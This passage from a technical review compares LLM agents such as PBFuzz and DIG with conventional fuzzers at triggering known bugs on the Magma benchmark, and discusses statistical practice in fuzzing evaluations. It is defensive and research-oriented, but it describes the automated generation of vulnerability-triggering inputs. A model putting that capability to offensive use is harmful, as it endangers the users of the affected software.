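Heelan's test was also closer to VulBench's than to Naptime's, although it was far harder than labelling a function. o3 explained the bug but did not write an input that triggered it, so no program could separate the true report from the false ones. In reply to a reader, Heelan wrote that if the results could be verified, it would not matter if 99% of them were nonsense. Six months later, Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) reported that the signal-to-noise ratio was improving as stronger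 models and specialised agents appeared, including Naptime's successor, Big Sleep.

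## One model on Magma, first with a single prompt and then as an agent

Glazunov and Brand's comparison used artificial programs of about 100 lines each. In late 2025, Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison on Magma's real libraries, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout. They ran an ablation, adding or removing parts of PBFuzz, their agent for triggering known bugs, to see how much each part contributed.

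### From 16 bugs to 57

The simplest version was a single prompt, built from a fixed template and including code that conventional analysis had picked out as relevant. The second was Cursor, a commercial coding agent, which could search and read the whole codebase and run commands. The third also gave the agent feedback on whether its inputs had reached and triggered the bug. The fourth added program-analysis tools, which show, for example, where a failed input diverged from the path to the bug. The full system added a fixed order of work, notes that persist between attempts, and conventional software that quickly tries many variations of an input.

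| Version | Bugs triggered | Gain over the previous version | Share of the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, five runs pooled | 16 | | |
| General coding agent | 38 | 22 | 54% |
| With reached and triggered signals | 44 | 6 | 15% |
| With program-analysis tools | 47 | 3 | 7% |
| Full PBFuzz | 57 | 10 | 24% |

The full system triggered 41 more bugs than the single prompt. Of those 41, 22 came with the step to an ordinary coding agent, before the team had added any tools designed for this task. (The paper's introduction gives the final total as 59, but its results section says 57.)

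The design favours the single prompt in one respect, because its 16 bugs are pooled from five runs, while each agent figure comes from one run. A bug counted if any of the five runs triggered it, which helps a lot with bugs that a model triggers only occasionally. If a prompt has a one-in-five chance of triggering a bug, the chance that at least one of five runs triggers it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The average single-prompt run must have triggered between 3.2 bugs, if no two runs triggered the same one, and 16, if all five triggered the same ones. So the gap between an average single-prompt run and one agent run is at least 22 bugs and possibly much larger.

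The comparison favours the agent, though, because it could do more work on each bug. PBFuzz had up to 30 minutes per target and used about 2.2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per vulnerability, at an average cost of $1.83. It made about 25 tool calls per bug in Lua and about 110 in libtiff. Its one run also covered 278 bug-harness pairs, so it had more than one chance at some bugs. The paper gives no cost for the single prompts, and the team did not try spending the agent's budget on a very large number of them. In Glazunov and Brand's corrected tests of memory corruption, the single-prompt score had stopped rising by the tenth attempt. More prompts might therefore not have closed much of the gap on Magma, but that is a guess based on an older model and much smaller programs.

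### The same bugs, one by one

Bao and colleagues later published a bug-by-bug list that includes results from Zeng's team for the plain coding agent and the full system. The full system triggered 57 bugs, including all 38 that the plain agent triggered. If the two versions were equally good and the difference came from luck, the plain agent should have triggered some bugs that the full system missed, so the gain of 19 bugs is very probably real.

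The smaller gains are less certain because PBFuzz's results vary between runs. In a separate reliability test, Zeng and colleagues ran it ten times on 23 bugs, chosen because every tool in the test could trigger them. PBFuzz triggered 18 of them every time and the other five only in some runs. Results on harder bugs probably vary more. If the experiment were repeated, the gain of three bugs from program-analysis tools could easily disappear, and the gain of six from feedback might shrink or grow.

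The plain agent came closest to PBFuzz on poppler, the PDF library, where it triggered 10 of the 12 bugs that PBFuzz triggered. It triggered four of seven in both libtiff and SQLite, and three of six in libxml2. By the listed times, it was faster than PBFuzz on 28 of the 38 bugs that both triggered, slower on nine and level on one. PBFuzz's extra steps therefore help it trigger bugs that the plain agent can't, but slow it down on the others.

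According to the list, the plain agent triggered nine of the 17 bugs that Zeng and colleagues highlight as successes of PBFuzz's design. PBFuzz triggered all 17, and none of the fuzzers in their comparison triggered any of them. The nine include three of the six bugs that PBFuzz could trigger only by using a different harness from Magma's. Without those six, the plain agent's total is 35 and the full system's is 51.

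### Why the single prompt fails

Zeng's team gives four main reasons. The ablation tests some of them better than others.

The first reason is that a fixed prompt leaves out some of the functions and data definitions that determine whether an input reaches the bug, such as the checksum routine in the picture viewer. Including all the possibly relevant code distracts the model. An agent can avoid both problems by looking up a definition when it needs one.

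The increase from 16 bugs to 38 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Cursor could also work in many steps, run commands and revise its approach, as well as look up code. A test of the explanation would be to give the model a single prompt containing exactly the code that a successful agent had read. If the model then triggered most of the agent's bugs, missing context would be the main cause. The team did not run that test, so its claim about context is based on its interpretation of the failed attempts.

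The second reason is that nothing checks a confident wrong answer. The plain agent sometimes declared success because its input looked plausible, although the input had not triggered the bug. In the ablation, adding only the reached and triggered signals raised the total from 38 to 44. An agent can use these signals to try again. The same gain can't be assumed for single prompts, because a check alone doesn't help a model that has no second turn in which to use the result.

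The third reason is that a model may stick to a wrong theory of the bug even when it gets a second turn, as the chatbots in Zeng and colleagues' early trials often did.

The team's main example is a buffer overflow in libxml2. It gave several chatbots the code of the program's entry function and of the faulty function. Only GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 wrote inputs that reached the faulty function, and no chatbot's input triggered the bug. Cursor with Sonnet 4.5 did better at first, correctly explaining how the overflow came about. But it built all its test files on the same structure, which could reach the faulty code but never fill the buffer, and it gave up after 15 files.

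Each of those files reached the bug without triggering it, so the agent couldn't tell whether any had come closer than the others. PBFuzz used a debugger to check how much of the buffer each file filled, found that the amount was low, and switched to a different structure. Of the 156 files it then generated and ran, 19 reached the bug and five triggered it. The example shows how detailed feedback can correct a wrong theory, but it covers only one bug, which was chosen for the paper to explain PBFuzz's design.

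The last two steps of the ablation also bear on this reason. The program-analysis tools help an agent find out why an input failed, and adding them raised the total by three bugs. The persistent notes are meant to stop the agent from returning to ideas already ruled out. But the team added the notes in the same step as the fixed order of work and the fast search, so it is unclear how many of the ten bugs gained in that step were due to the notes. In Shi and colleagues' CyberGym-E2E tests, agents that had failed a task got a summary of the failed run, targeted feedback and a fresh start. Their success rate rose by five to seven percentage points, though a second try without feedback might also have produced some of that gain.

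The full system can also get stuck. On another libxml2 bug, it ran 4,000 inputs without changing the one setting that mattered, because it had classified that setting as unrelated.

The fourth reason is poor precision. In the picture viewer, a long caption also changes the checksum and may change a size recorded elsewhere in the file. A model that writes the file directly has to get all of these right at once, which PBFuzz's input generator is meant to avoid.

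The evidence for this reason comes from case studies and earlier research that the paper cites, and it is weaker than it first appears. To show the value of the fast search, Zeng and colleagues describe two poppler bugs that require changes to several linked parts of a file. According to the list from Bao and colleagues, the plain agent triggered both without the fast search, one of them in two minutes. The plain agent also wrote scripts to produce its files, and a script can keep linked values consistent by itself. These two cases therefore support letting a model write and run code, which any coding agent can do, but they provide little evidence about the part that was special to PBFuzz.

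The program-analysis tools may have added so little because Magma's seeds already reach 60 of the bugs. An agent therefore seldom needs help working out why an input didn't reach a bug. The tool for this accounted for 1.9% of PBFuzz's 13,278 tool calls. The team credits some of the gain to another tool, which looked up the seeds that already reached a bug, so part of it came from the seeds Magma supplies. The team also switched off the analysis tools for some OpenSSL targets because the preparation took hours.

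On CyberGym, program analysis seems to have helped more. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) reports tests with DeepSeek 3.1, which had been one of the weakest models when run in CyberGym's own agent. With guidance from program analysis, the model triggered at least 53% more bugs than each of the four best agents from the original benchmark. Static and dynamic analysis contributed about equally.

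### Other models in the same scaffold

Zeng and colleagues also kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model. They ran four models once each on 28 bugs in SQLite and libtiff, with 30 minutes per bug. According to the paper's text, Sonnet 4.5 triggered 14, GPT-5 triggered 11, Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking triggered 10, and xAI's Grok-4 triggered four. The paper's per-bug times instead show 12 for GPT-5 and 11 for Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking.

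Grok-4's score is probably a poor measure of how well it understands bugs, because it had trouble writing tool calls in the format PBFuzz required and spent much of its time on failed calls. It might have scored higher in a scaffold with simpler tools. Sonnet 4.5 had an advantage because it was PBFuzz's default model and the team presumably developed the system with it. A ranking of models in one scaffold therefore partly measures how well each model suits that scaffold.

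The other three models are too close to rank on one run each. Sonnet 4.5 triggered three bugs that GPT-5 missed, and GPT-5 triggered one that Sonnet missed. The paper says extended thinking led the model to overthink instead of following PBFuzz's fixed order of work, and cites a bug that took 279 seconds with extended thinking and 143 without. But on the ten bugs that both modes triggered, extended thinking was slower on five and faster on five, including one that took it about six minutes and the standard mode twenty. Extended thinking did trigger three fewer bugs overall, which could be a real effect or chance.

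Together the four models triggered 17 of the 28 bugs, three more than Sonnet 4.5 alone. Two of those three are among four PBFuzz failures that the team blames on how developers train language models, which it thinks makes them produce well-formed files even when a bug needs a malformed one. In the same scaffold, GPT-5 triggered one of the two, and Grok-4 triggered the other in under three minutes. The tendency may be real in Sonnet 4.5, but it doesn't prevent all language models from triggering these bugs.

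Bao and colleagues compared models in their own system, DIG, on 170 bug-program pairs, with its fuzzer switched off to test the agent alone. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 58%, Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 55%, GPT-5 on 50% and DeepSeek 3.2 on 28%. (Another passage in the paper gives 53%, 51%, 45% and 34%, without explaining the difference.) Sonnet 4.5 is again ahead of GPT-5 by a modest margin. Gemini 3 Flash came within three points of Sonnet but cost $93 for the whole set, compared with $516.

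### DIG with and without its agent

DIG also provides evidence on how much the agentic part matters. A language model reads the patch that fixed a bug and writes down the condition that triggers the bug. An agent then improves a program that generates input files, step by step, until the files come close to meeting that condition. Finally, a directed fuzzer makes small random changes to the files and keeps the versions that come closer still.

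For the ablation, Bao and colleagues randomly picked two bugs that DIG can trigger from each of Magma's nine libraries. The full system triggered all 18. Without the fuzzer it triggered 13, and without the agentic part it triggered 7. In the last version, the model still wrote an input generator from a prompt, but it had no tools for reading or analysing the program.

The score of 18 out of 18 is not very informative, because the team sampled only from DIG's successes. This also puts the reduced versions at a disadvantage, since the sample excludes any bug that only a reduced version could trigger. Comparing the reduced versions with each other is more informative. The agent without the fuzzer triggered 13 bugs, nearly twice as many as the seven triggered by the prompt with the fuzzer. A prompt without the fuzzer would probably have triggered fewer than seven, but the team did not test one.

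The fuzzer with a prompt triggered two bugs that the agent alone missed, and three others apparently needed both the agent and the fuzzer. One of the two was a libtiff bug involving two stored sizes that normally agree but can differ under certain settings. The agent did not work out how the sizes were related, but the fuzzer could trigger the bug without that information because it could measure whether each random change brought the program closer to the fault.

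DIG triggered 80 of the 138 bugs using Sonnet 4.5. The same model has scored 16, 38, 57 and 80 on this benchmark, depending on the setup. DIG had 24 hours, compared with half an hour for PBFuzz, but according to the paper's timings it triggered 68 of its 80 bugs within the first half hour. DIG also includes a conventional fuzzer, so its score reflects more than the model and its tools.

### Conditions behind these results

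The PBFuzz and DIG papers share their first two authors, and the DIG paper takes its figures for PBFuzz and Cursor from the PBFuzz team without rerunning either system. The two ablations are separate experiments, but they are not independent confirmation from another laboratory. Each team also had an interest in showing that its own additions helped. That doesn't cast doubt on the largest improvement, from a single prompt to an off-the-shelf coding agent, because neither was the team's own addition. If anything, the team had a reason to want the plain agent to do badly.

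Most of the figures come from single runs, because the models are expensive. To check how much results vary between runs, Bao and colleagues ran DIG five times on each of 18 bugs chosen at random from the nine libraries. It succeeded in 86 of the 90 runs, but it triggered one bug in only two of five runs, and the time for another ranged from two to 44 minutes. So the total from a single run is probably accurate to within a few bugs, but success or failure on any one hard bug can be luck.

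The agents in Zeng's tests were also given a large part of the answer: each bug's location and trigger condition. This may be a smaller advantage for bugs with a published patch, because a model can often work out the condition from the patch. Bao and colleagues had a model write the condition from the patch and the public description for 135 bugs, and 122 of its answers were correct. Of those, 81 were identical to the reference, 34 were worded differently but equivalent, and seven were stricter than necessary but still valid. Each answer cost about 12 cents. An unfixed bug has no patch to read, and these results don't show how large the advantage would be in that case.

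The results may not carry over to software unlike Magma's. Zeng's team expects logic errors to need more sophisticated analysis, and it has not tested file formats unfamiliar to the model. Such formats could lower both scores, and could also widen the gap between the single prompt and the agent, since a single prompt relies entirely on its contents and what the model learned in training, while an agent can examine the code that reads the file. The model may also have been trained on Magma's bugs. That is less of a problem for comparing the versions in Zeng's ablation than for judging the totals, because every version used the same model.

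### Newer models

Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old. The closest recent test is *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, September 2026). Each of its 60 main tasks is to find an input that makes a real C or C++ program take a specified branch, meaning one outcome of a decision in the code. This resembles triggering a bug, because the input must first reach the right function and then satisfy an exact condition there. The team found the branches by fuzzing, so it knew each was reachable.

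Seven models from four Chinese developers attempted the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once without feedback and once with a tool that scored how close an input came to triggering the vulnerability. On average, they passed 19.3% of tasks without feedback and 36.4% with it. With feedback, the share of attempts that reached the right function rose from 62.6% to 75.2%, and the share of those that also met the condition for triggering the vulnerability rose from 30.8% to 48.4%.

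| Model | Passed without feedback | Passed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% |

The strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, gained the least from feedback. It passed 30 tasks without feedback and 33 with it, while the other models gained between 10 and 27 percentage points. A good enough model may be able to work out from the code much of what a weaker one has to learn by trial and error. The result is only a hint of a trend, because each model had one attempt per task and only one model was at the top.

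More reasoning helped GLM-5.1 in the tests by Shi, Lin and colleagues, whereas extended thinking gave a weak result in PBFuzz. Without feedback, the model passed four tasks at low reasoning effort, two at medium and 11 at high, so its results didn't improve steadily with effort. With feedback, it passed 15 at low effort and 23 at high.

Results still depended heavily on the scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max passed 30% of tasks with feedback in Claude Code, 13.3% in its developer's coding agent and none in a third scaffold, Terminus 2. More tool calls did not explain the differences. Kimi-K2.6 typically made over three times as many in Terminus 2 as in its developer's agent, but passed far fewer tasks.

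A specialised scaffold can also matter more than a better model. *Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two of Anthropic's cheaper models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, in a system built to find memory-safety bugs. Haiku suggests many possible bugs, and Sonnet tries to trigger the most promising. On 100 projects from CyberGym, at a similar cost per system, Revelio found 175 vulnerabilities, Claude Code with the stronger Opus 4.7 found 55, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 found 39. These figures can't be compared with those from Magma, because the task was to find any memory-safety bug rather than to trigger a named one. They do suggest that moving from a general agent to a specialised one, the last step in Zeng's ablation, still helped with the models of mid-2026.

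Neither of these newer studies includes a true single prompt. Even without feedback, the models in *SWE-Test* worked as agents that could explore the source code, so the test corresponds to the step from 38 bugs to 44, not the larger one from 16 to 38. Nobody appears to have repeated the Magma ablation with late-2026 models, so the current gap is unmeasured. It may have narrowed, because newer models reason at length before they answer and would probably trigger more than 16 bugs from one prompt. But they are also better at using tools, so an agent built on one of them would also score higher.

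## How fuzzers are tested, and what a 24-hour limit measures

Most of the agent results on Magma come from single runs. Fuzzing researchers often relied on single runs too. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen of the papers did not give the number of trials, which probably means that each fuzzer ran only once.

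A fuzzer makes random choices, so two trials with the same settings can give very different results. Klees and colleagues ran 30 trials each of AFL, a popular coverage-guided fuzzer, and AFLFast, a modified version of it, on nm, a utility that lists the names used in compiled programs. The median number of crashing inputs found was 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. But one AFL trial found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast trial found about 800, so a researcher who had run only those two would have preferred AFL.

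### Rules for a fair test

Klees and colleagues recommended running many trials and applying a statistical test. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the trials of both fuzzers together and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two groups at least as clearly. On gif2png, an image converter, AFLFast's median was 51 crashes and AFL's was 39, but the difference was not statistically significant even with 30 trials each.

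They also wanted researchers to count known bugs instead of crashes. In one experiment, 57,142 supposedly different crashing inputs remained after AFL removed duplicates. The team then applied the program's later patches one by one and found that nine fixes stopped all the crashes. AFLFast had found many more of these supposedly distinct crashes than AFL, but a run of AFLFast was only slightly more likely to find more bugs than a run of AFL.

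Researchers should also describe their seeds exactly, try several sets (including an empty file), and run each trial for at least 24 hours, because a longer run includes the results for every shorter limit. A fair test gives every fuzzer the same processor time, for example one core each for the same number of hours.

Hazimeh and colleagues, who developed Magma, followed most of this advice in 2020. They ran each of their seven fuzzers ten times for 24 hours and ten times for seven days, all with the same seeds and memory limits, using 200,000 processor-hours in total. On most libraries, the test showed no clear difference between AFL, AFLFast and two other relatives of AFL, despite AFLFast's large lead on nm. Honggfuzz and MOPT-AFL did significantly better than the rest on three of the seven libraries. No fuzzer triggered more than 37 bugs within a day. All seven consistently triggered the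 same 17 bugs, so those bugs can help identify a broken fuzzer but can't show which good fuzzer is better.

### How often papers break the rules

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers, picked at random from 289 that had appeared at leading conferences since 2018.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No measure of uncertainty | 73% |
| No statistical test | 63% |
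| No standard benchmark | 61% |
| Fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment | 55% |
| Seed files not disclosed | 50% |
| Number of processor cores not stated | 25% |
| Unequal computing resources | 5% |

Researchers have adopted the 24-hour limit more readily. Of the 150 papers, 56% ran at least one experiment for 24 hours, and only 27% used a limit under 23 hours. Six of the papers used Magma.

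Some of the papers that did use a statistical test ran too few trials for it. With three trials per fuzzer, the six results can be ranked and the ranks split between the two fuzzers in 20 ways. Even if every trial of one fuzzer beats every trial of the other, a split that extreme would occur by chance in 2 of 20 cases, or 10%. The difference therefore can't be significant at the usual 5% level, however large it is.

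Only eight papers gave the fuzzers they compared unequal resources, and most of these favoured the new tool. Four gave their own fuzzer preparation time that didn't count towards the limit, and one gave its own fuzzer twice as many cores.

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce parts of eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. One of the papers presented MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory, and reported that it found far more unique crashes than AFL. When Schloegel's team traced the crashes in three programs to their causes, AFL had found four bugs and MemLock three.

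Counting newly discovered vulnerabilities isn't a reliable alternative. The team checked 339 CVEs that 35 of the papers reported finding, and developers had fixed or at least acknowledged only 43% of them.

### Why each new bug takes longer

A 24-hour limit would matter less if fuzzers found bugs at a steady rate. They find the easy ones quickly and then slow down. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, describe this with a simple model. Let pᵢ be the chance that one random input triggers bug i. The chance that n inputs all miss the bug is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

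S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

If one input in a million triggers a bug, a fuzzer has about a 10% chance of finding it within 100,000 inputs, a 63% chance within a million, and an almost 100% chance within ten million. Each bug therefore goes from very unlikely to be found to nearly certain to be found over a fairly narrow range of effort, and the total found depends on how many bugs have passed through that range.

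Böhme and Falk assume that the chances of finding each bug follow a power law, with a few common bugs and many rare ones. In their simulation, each bug is about half as likely to be found as the one before. Suppose a program's bugs typically take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 hours to find. A 24-hour run finds about five of them, and a seven-day run finds about eight. In general, finding each additional bug requires doubling the total effort, so the effort grows exponentially with the number of bugs found.

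A fuzzer seven times as fast would also find about eight of these bugs, instead of five, in a day. A small difference in bug counts can therefore reflect a large difference in speed.

The formula keeps each pᵢ constant, so it applies only to a fuzzer that does not learn from earlier inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzers do learn, and for them Böhme and Falk rely on experiments with AFL and LLVM's libFuzzer on almost 300 programs. On 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, the number of additional vulnerabilities found rose in a nearly straight line with each doubling of effort, and the line accounted for at least 97% of the variation. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded times of existing runs by two, four and so on. This assumes that machines can share their discoveries instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do worse.

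The exponential growth in effort applies to finding *additional* bugs, and it disappears if all bugs are equally likely to be triggered or only one is left. For a single known bug, doubling the effort roughly doubles the chance of success until success becomes likely. The law also describes one fuzzer at a time. A different tool can have quite different chances of triggering the same bugs, so one fuzzer's slowdown doesn't set a limit for others.

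One core for one day is little computing time by industrial standards. Böhme and Falk report that Google had been fuzzing Chrome and more than 160 open-source projects on over 25,000 machines since 2016. A fuzzer that misses a bug in a standard 24-hour test may well find it in ordinary use.

### Runs that end before success

When a trial reaches its time limit without triggering the bug, the researcher knows only that success would have taken longer than the limit. Statisticians call such a trial censored. On hard bugs, most trials can be censored, and an average that ignores the censoring is then badly wrong.

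Suppose a fuzzer has ten trials on one bug, with a 24-hour limit. It triggers the bug after one hour in the first trial and after two hours in the second, and the other eight trials run out of time. The median of the successful times is 1.5 hours, which makes the fuzzer look fast, although it failed in 80% of its trials.

The restricted mean counts each censored trial at the full limit: (1 + 2 + 8 × 24) / 10 = 19.5 hours. This is the average time a trial spent without success during its first 24 hours. It doesn't estimate the fuzzer's average time to trigger the bug, which could be several days, or infinite if some trials would never succeed. The restricted mean also depends on the limit. If the same trials had run for seven days without another success, it would be 134.7 hours.

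Suppose a second fuzzer triggers the bug in all ten trials, after exactly six hours each time. By the median of successes it is four times slower than the first (6 hours against 1.5), but by the restricted mean it is more than three times faster (6 hours against 19.5). With a three-hour limit, however, the second fuzzer would have no successes and the first would have the lower restricted mean (2.7 hours against 3.0), so which fuzzer is better depends on whether the user has three hours or a day.

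The Kaplan-Meier estimate, the general method for such data, estimates the survival probability, which is the chance that the bug is still untriggered at a given time. It starts at 1, and whenever a trial succeeds, it is multiplied by the share of the trials still running that did not succeed at that moment. For the first fuzzer, it drops to 9/10 = 0.9 after one hour and to 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 after two hours, then stays there until the limit. The area under this curve is 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 × 22 = 19.5 hours, which is again the restricted mean. The median survival time is the time at which the curve falls to 0.5. This curve doesn't fall that low within the limit, so the correct median to report is "more than 24 hours".

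The method is most useful when trials stop at different times. If a computer had failed after 90 minutes and ended one of the eight unsuccessful trials, only eight trials would have been running at two hours. The estimate would then drop to 0.9 × 7/8 = 0.79. The method counts the interrupted trial for the 90 minutes it ran, without assuming how it would have ended.

Hazimeh and colleagues used Kaplan-Meier curves for Magma from the start. In their 24-hour runs, 19 of the 43 triggered bugs took more than 20 hours on average. An average so close to the limit usually means most trials failed to trigger the bug.

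Studies of directed fuzzers measure how long a fuzzer takes to expose one chosen bug. Many trials reach the time limit first, and the studies often handle these censored runs badly. *LIBAFLGO* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues, 2025) checked 12 such papers. Five dropped a bug from the comparison if any trial on it had timed out, which can favour tools that do well on small, easy programs. Four recorded the time limit as if it were the measured time, and another recorded the limit plus one hour.

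The Mann-Whitney test is also problematic here because the true order of the trials that timed out is unknown. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, recommend survival analysis methods instead. Geretto and colleagues suggest one such method, the logrank test, which compares two groups of runs without needing the order of those that timed out. Kim and colleagues ran five directed fuzzers on 12 bugs, using 30 processor-years, and found that the usual numbers of repetitions were often too small for such variable results.

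### When the ranking changes

Klees and colleagues' experiments on nm show how much a ranking of fuzzers can depend on the set-up. The table gives the median number of crashes.

| Seeds | Time limit | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 |
| One small compiled program | 24 hours | 23 | 24 |
| Three sample files | 6 hours | 0 | 4 |
| Three sample files | 24 hours | 14 | 8 |

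AFLFast is far ahead in the first row and level in the second. With three sample files, it leads after six hours but trails after 24, and both differences are statistically significant. These are crash counts, so the fuzzers may differ less in the number of bugs they found.

Magma's longer runs produced a similar reversal with known bugs. Honggfuzz was fastest in the 24-hour runs, but MOPT-AFL became the most successful fuzzer over seven days. After the first day, MOPT-AFL triggered 11 more bugs, none of which honggfuzz triggered.

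Good seeds can matter more than the choice of fuzzer. *SeedSmith* (2026) replaced Magma's default seeds with new ones, some of them written by a language model, and tested four fuzzers on 23 bugs. The new seeds made the fuzzers roughly 8 to 21 times faster (geometric mean). Generated seeds triggered five of the bugs without any fuzzing.

The software version can also skew a comparison. If one fuzzer finds ten bugs in a program and the developers fix them, that fuzzer will look weak when a second team tests it on the repaired version, because the bugs it was good at finding are gone. Hazimeh and colleagues call this problem version divergence. Magma avoids it by putting known bugs back, but its rankings still change between Magma versions. In the 24-hour tests of version 1.3, Hazimeh and colleagues report that AFL++ triggered 40 bugs, honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. In 2020, honggfuzz led,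 and AFL++ mostly did about as well as plain AFL. Both the fuzzers and the libraries had changed since then, so it is unclear which change reversed the order.

A day is also too long for the many developers who automatically test every code change and want an answer within minutes. *Directed or Undirected* proposes ten-minute runs on Magma programs for them. The fuzzers start from a saturated corpus, a collection of inputs from earlier fuzzing that has stopped yielding new coverage. Starting from such a corpus is realistic for a project with a long history of fuzzing, but Schloegel and colleagues note that Google's benchmark team advises against it for general comparisons because fuzzers can barely improve on it.

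### Directed and coverage-guided fuzzers

Geretto and colleagues used Magma to test the expectation that a directed fuzzer triggers a known bug sooner than a fuzzer that explores the whole program. Most earlier papers had compared new directed fuzzers with AFLGo, which is based on AFL and lacks nearly all the improvements that ordinary fuzzers have gained since. A new method could therefore look good simply because AFLGo was old and slow.

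The team rebuilt the methods of three directed fuzzers (AFLGo, Hawkeye and DAFL) on top of LibAFL, a modern coverage-guided fuzzer, and compared them with plain LibAFL. They also ran a fourth directed fuzzer, Beacon, in its original form. The test covered 40 bug-harness pairs, with 16 trials of 24 hours each.

None of the directed fuzzers beat plain LibAFL overall. AFLGo's method was significantly faster than LibAFL on one pair and slower on six, although in about half of those six, the bug took so little time that a few extra seconds of preparation made AFLGo's method slower. It still did better overall than the newer directed methods.

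Much of the newer methods' trouble came from having to analyse the whole program before fuzzing starts, usually again for each new target. Preparing SQLite took about 40 seconds for plain LibAFL and over two hours for Hawkeye's method. LibAFL could trigger one of the SQLite bugs within minutes. For three OpenSSL bugs, Beacon's preparation took between 35 and 40 hours, longer than the entire test. Many earlier papers left preparation time out of their results.

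Directed fuzzing sometimes helped a great deal. DAFL's method triggered one poppler bug in every trial, with a median time of 14 minutes including preparation, while plain LibAFL triggered it in half its trials, with a median of 20 hours. The directed methods also did well on several bugs in libsndfile, which is small and quick to prepare.

The choice of bugs may have favoured LibAFL, because Geretto and colleagues kept only those that LibAFL had reached in preliminary seven-day runs. They defend this by arguing that a directed fuzzer only changes the order of the search, so an ordinary fuzzer with enough time can reach the same code. But the selection could still exclude a bug that a directed fuzzer reaches in an hour and LibAFL doesn't reach in a week. The rebuilt methods may also differ from the originals, and the rebuilt version of DAFL's analysis was an approximation.

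In this test, every fuzzer ran for a day on each bug. In an ordinary Magma run, a coverage-guided fuzzer runs for one day per harness, and that day covers all the bugs in the library. SQLite has 20 bugs and one harness, so a 24-hour limit can mean 20 days of processor time in one study and one day in another.

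## Agents against fuzzers on Magma

Two teams have compared agents with fuzzers on Magma's 138 bugs, and the agent triggered more bugs both times. In late 2025, PBFuzz triggered 57 bugs and the best fuzzer triggered 49. In June 2026, DIG triggered 80 and the best fuzzer triggered 52. But the agents and fuzzers had different information, time limits, harnesses and numbers of runs, and some of these differences helped the agents while others helped the fuzzers.

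### The two races

Zeng and colleagues ran PBFuzz once on each bug-harness pair, for at most 30 minutes. They ran the conventional fuzzers ten times for 24 hours each and credited a fuzzer with every bug it triggered in any of the ten runs. The strongest was AFL++ with CmpLog, an option that records the values a program compares its input with, so the fuzzer can try copying them into the input. They also tested two directed fuzzers, AFLGo and SelectFuzz, and G2Fuzz, in which a language model writes programs that generate input files and AFL++ then varies the files.

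Bao and colleagues ran DIG once per target for up to 24 hours. They reran most of the fuzzers ten times for 24 hours each, as in the first study, but took the results for PBFuzz and the plain coding agent, Cursor, from that study. The table shows how many bugs each tool triggered. The first study's totals for plain AFL++, SelectFuzz and G2Fuzz are counts from its list of times per bug.

| Tool | First study (2025) | Second study (2026) |
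|---|---|---|
| DIG | not tested | 80 |
| PBFuzz | 57 | 57 (copied) |
| AFL++ | 47 | 52 |
| AFL++ with CmpLog | 49 | 51 |
| AFLGo | 41 | 45 |
| Cursor | 38 | 38 (copied) |
| SelectFuzz | 32 | 37 |
| G2Fuzz | 36 | 28 |

Both studies are consistent with Geretto and colleagues' finding that modern coverage-guided fuzzers usually do better than directed ones, even when the task is to trigger a known bug.

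### Which bugs each side triggered

PBFuzz and AFL++ with CmpLog triggered 38 bugs in common. PBFuzz triggered 19 that AFL++ missed, and AFL++ triggered 11 that PBFuzz missed, so running both would have triggered 68. AFLGo triggered nine bugs that PBFuzz missed, and PBFuzz triggered 25 that AFLGo missed, based on the paper's times per bug. The paper's text gives 18 instead of 25, but only 25 fits the totals of 57 bugs for PBFuzz and 41 for AFLGo.

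PBFuzz triggered 17 bugs that no fuzzer in the first study triggered. Six of these involved a different harness. According to Zeng and colleagues, the other 11 require several linked changes to a file, several nested conditions, or a particular sequence of program states. Random changes rarely satisfy such requirements.

However, a fuzzer may still be able to trigger a bug that no fuzzer triggered in one experiment. In the second study, conventional fuzzers triggered three of those 11 bugs. Two were poppler bugs that Zeng and colleagues had described as beyond random mutation. The fuzzers' average times on them were above 20 hours, so most runs probably failed. The third, in libsndfile, took the fuzzer FOX about five and a half hours on average.

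Zeng and colleagues also examined ten bugs that PBFuzz missed. On three, the agent had ignored a part of the program that seemed unrelated but affected the bug. On another three, it identified the condition but tried only the common ways of encoding a value in the file. The remaining four needed malformed files, but the agent kept writing valid ones. A fuzzer doesn't rely on such assumptions, so it is as likely to cut a picture file off in the middle of the caption as to change a letter.

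The paper presents these ten as the bugs that AFL++ with CmpLog triggered and PBFuzz missed, but the times it reports for each bug show 11 such bugs. The ten include two bugs that AFL++ with CmpLog didn't trigger but other tools, including plain AFL++, did. They also omit three libsndfile bugs that it did trigger. Directed fuzzers triggered each of those three in under seven minutes, and the paper doesn't explain why PBFuzz missed them.

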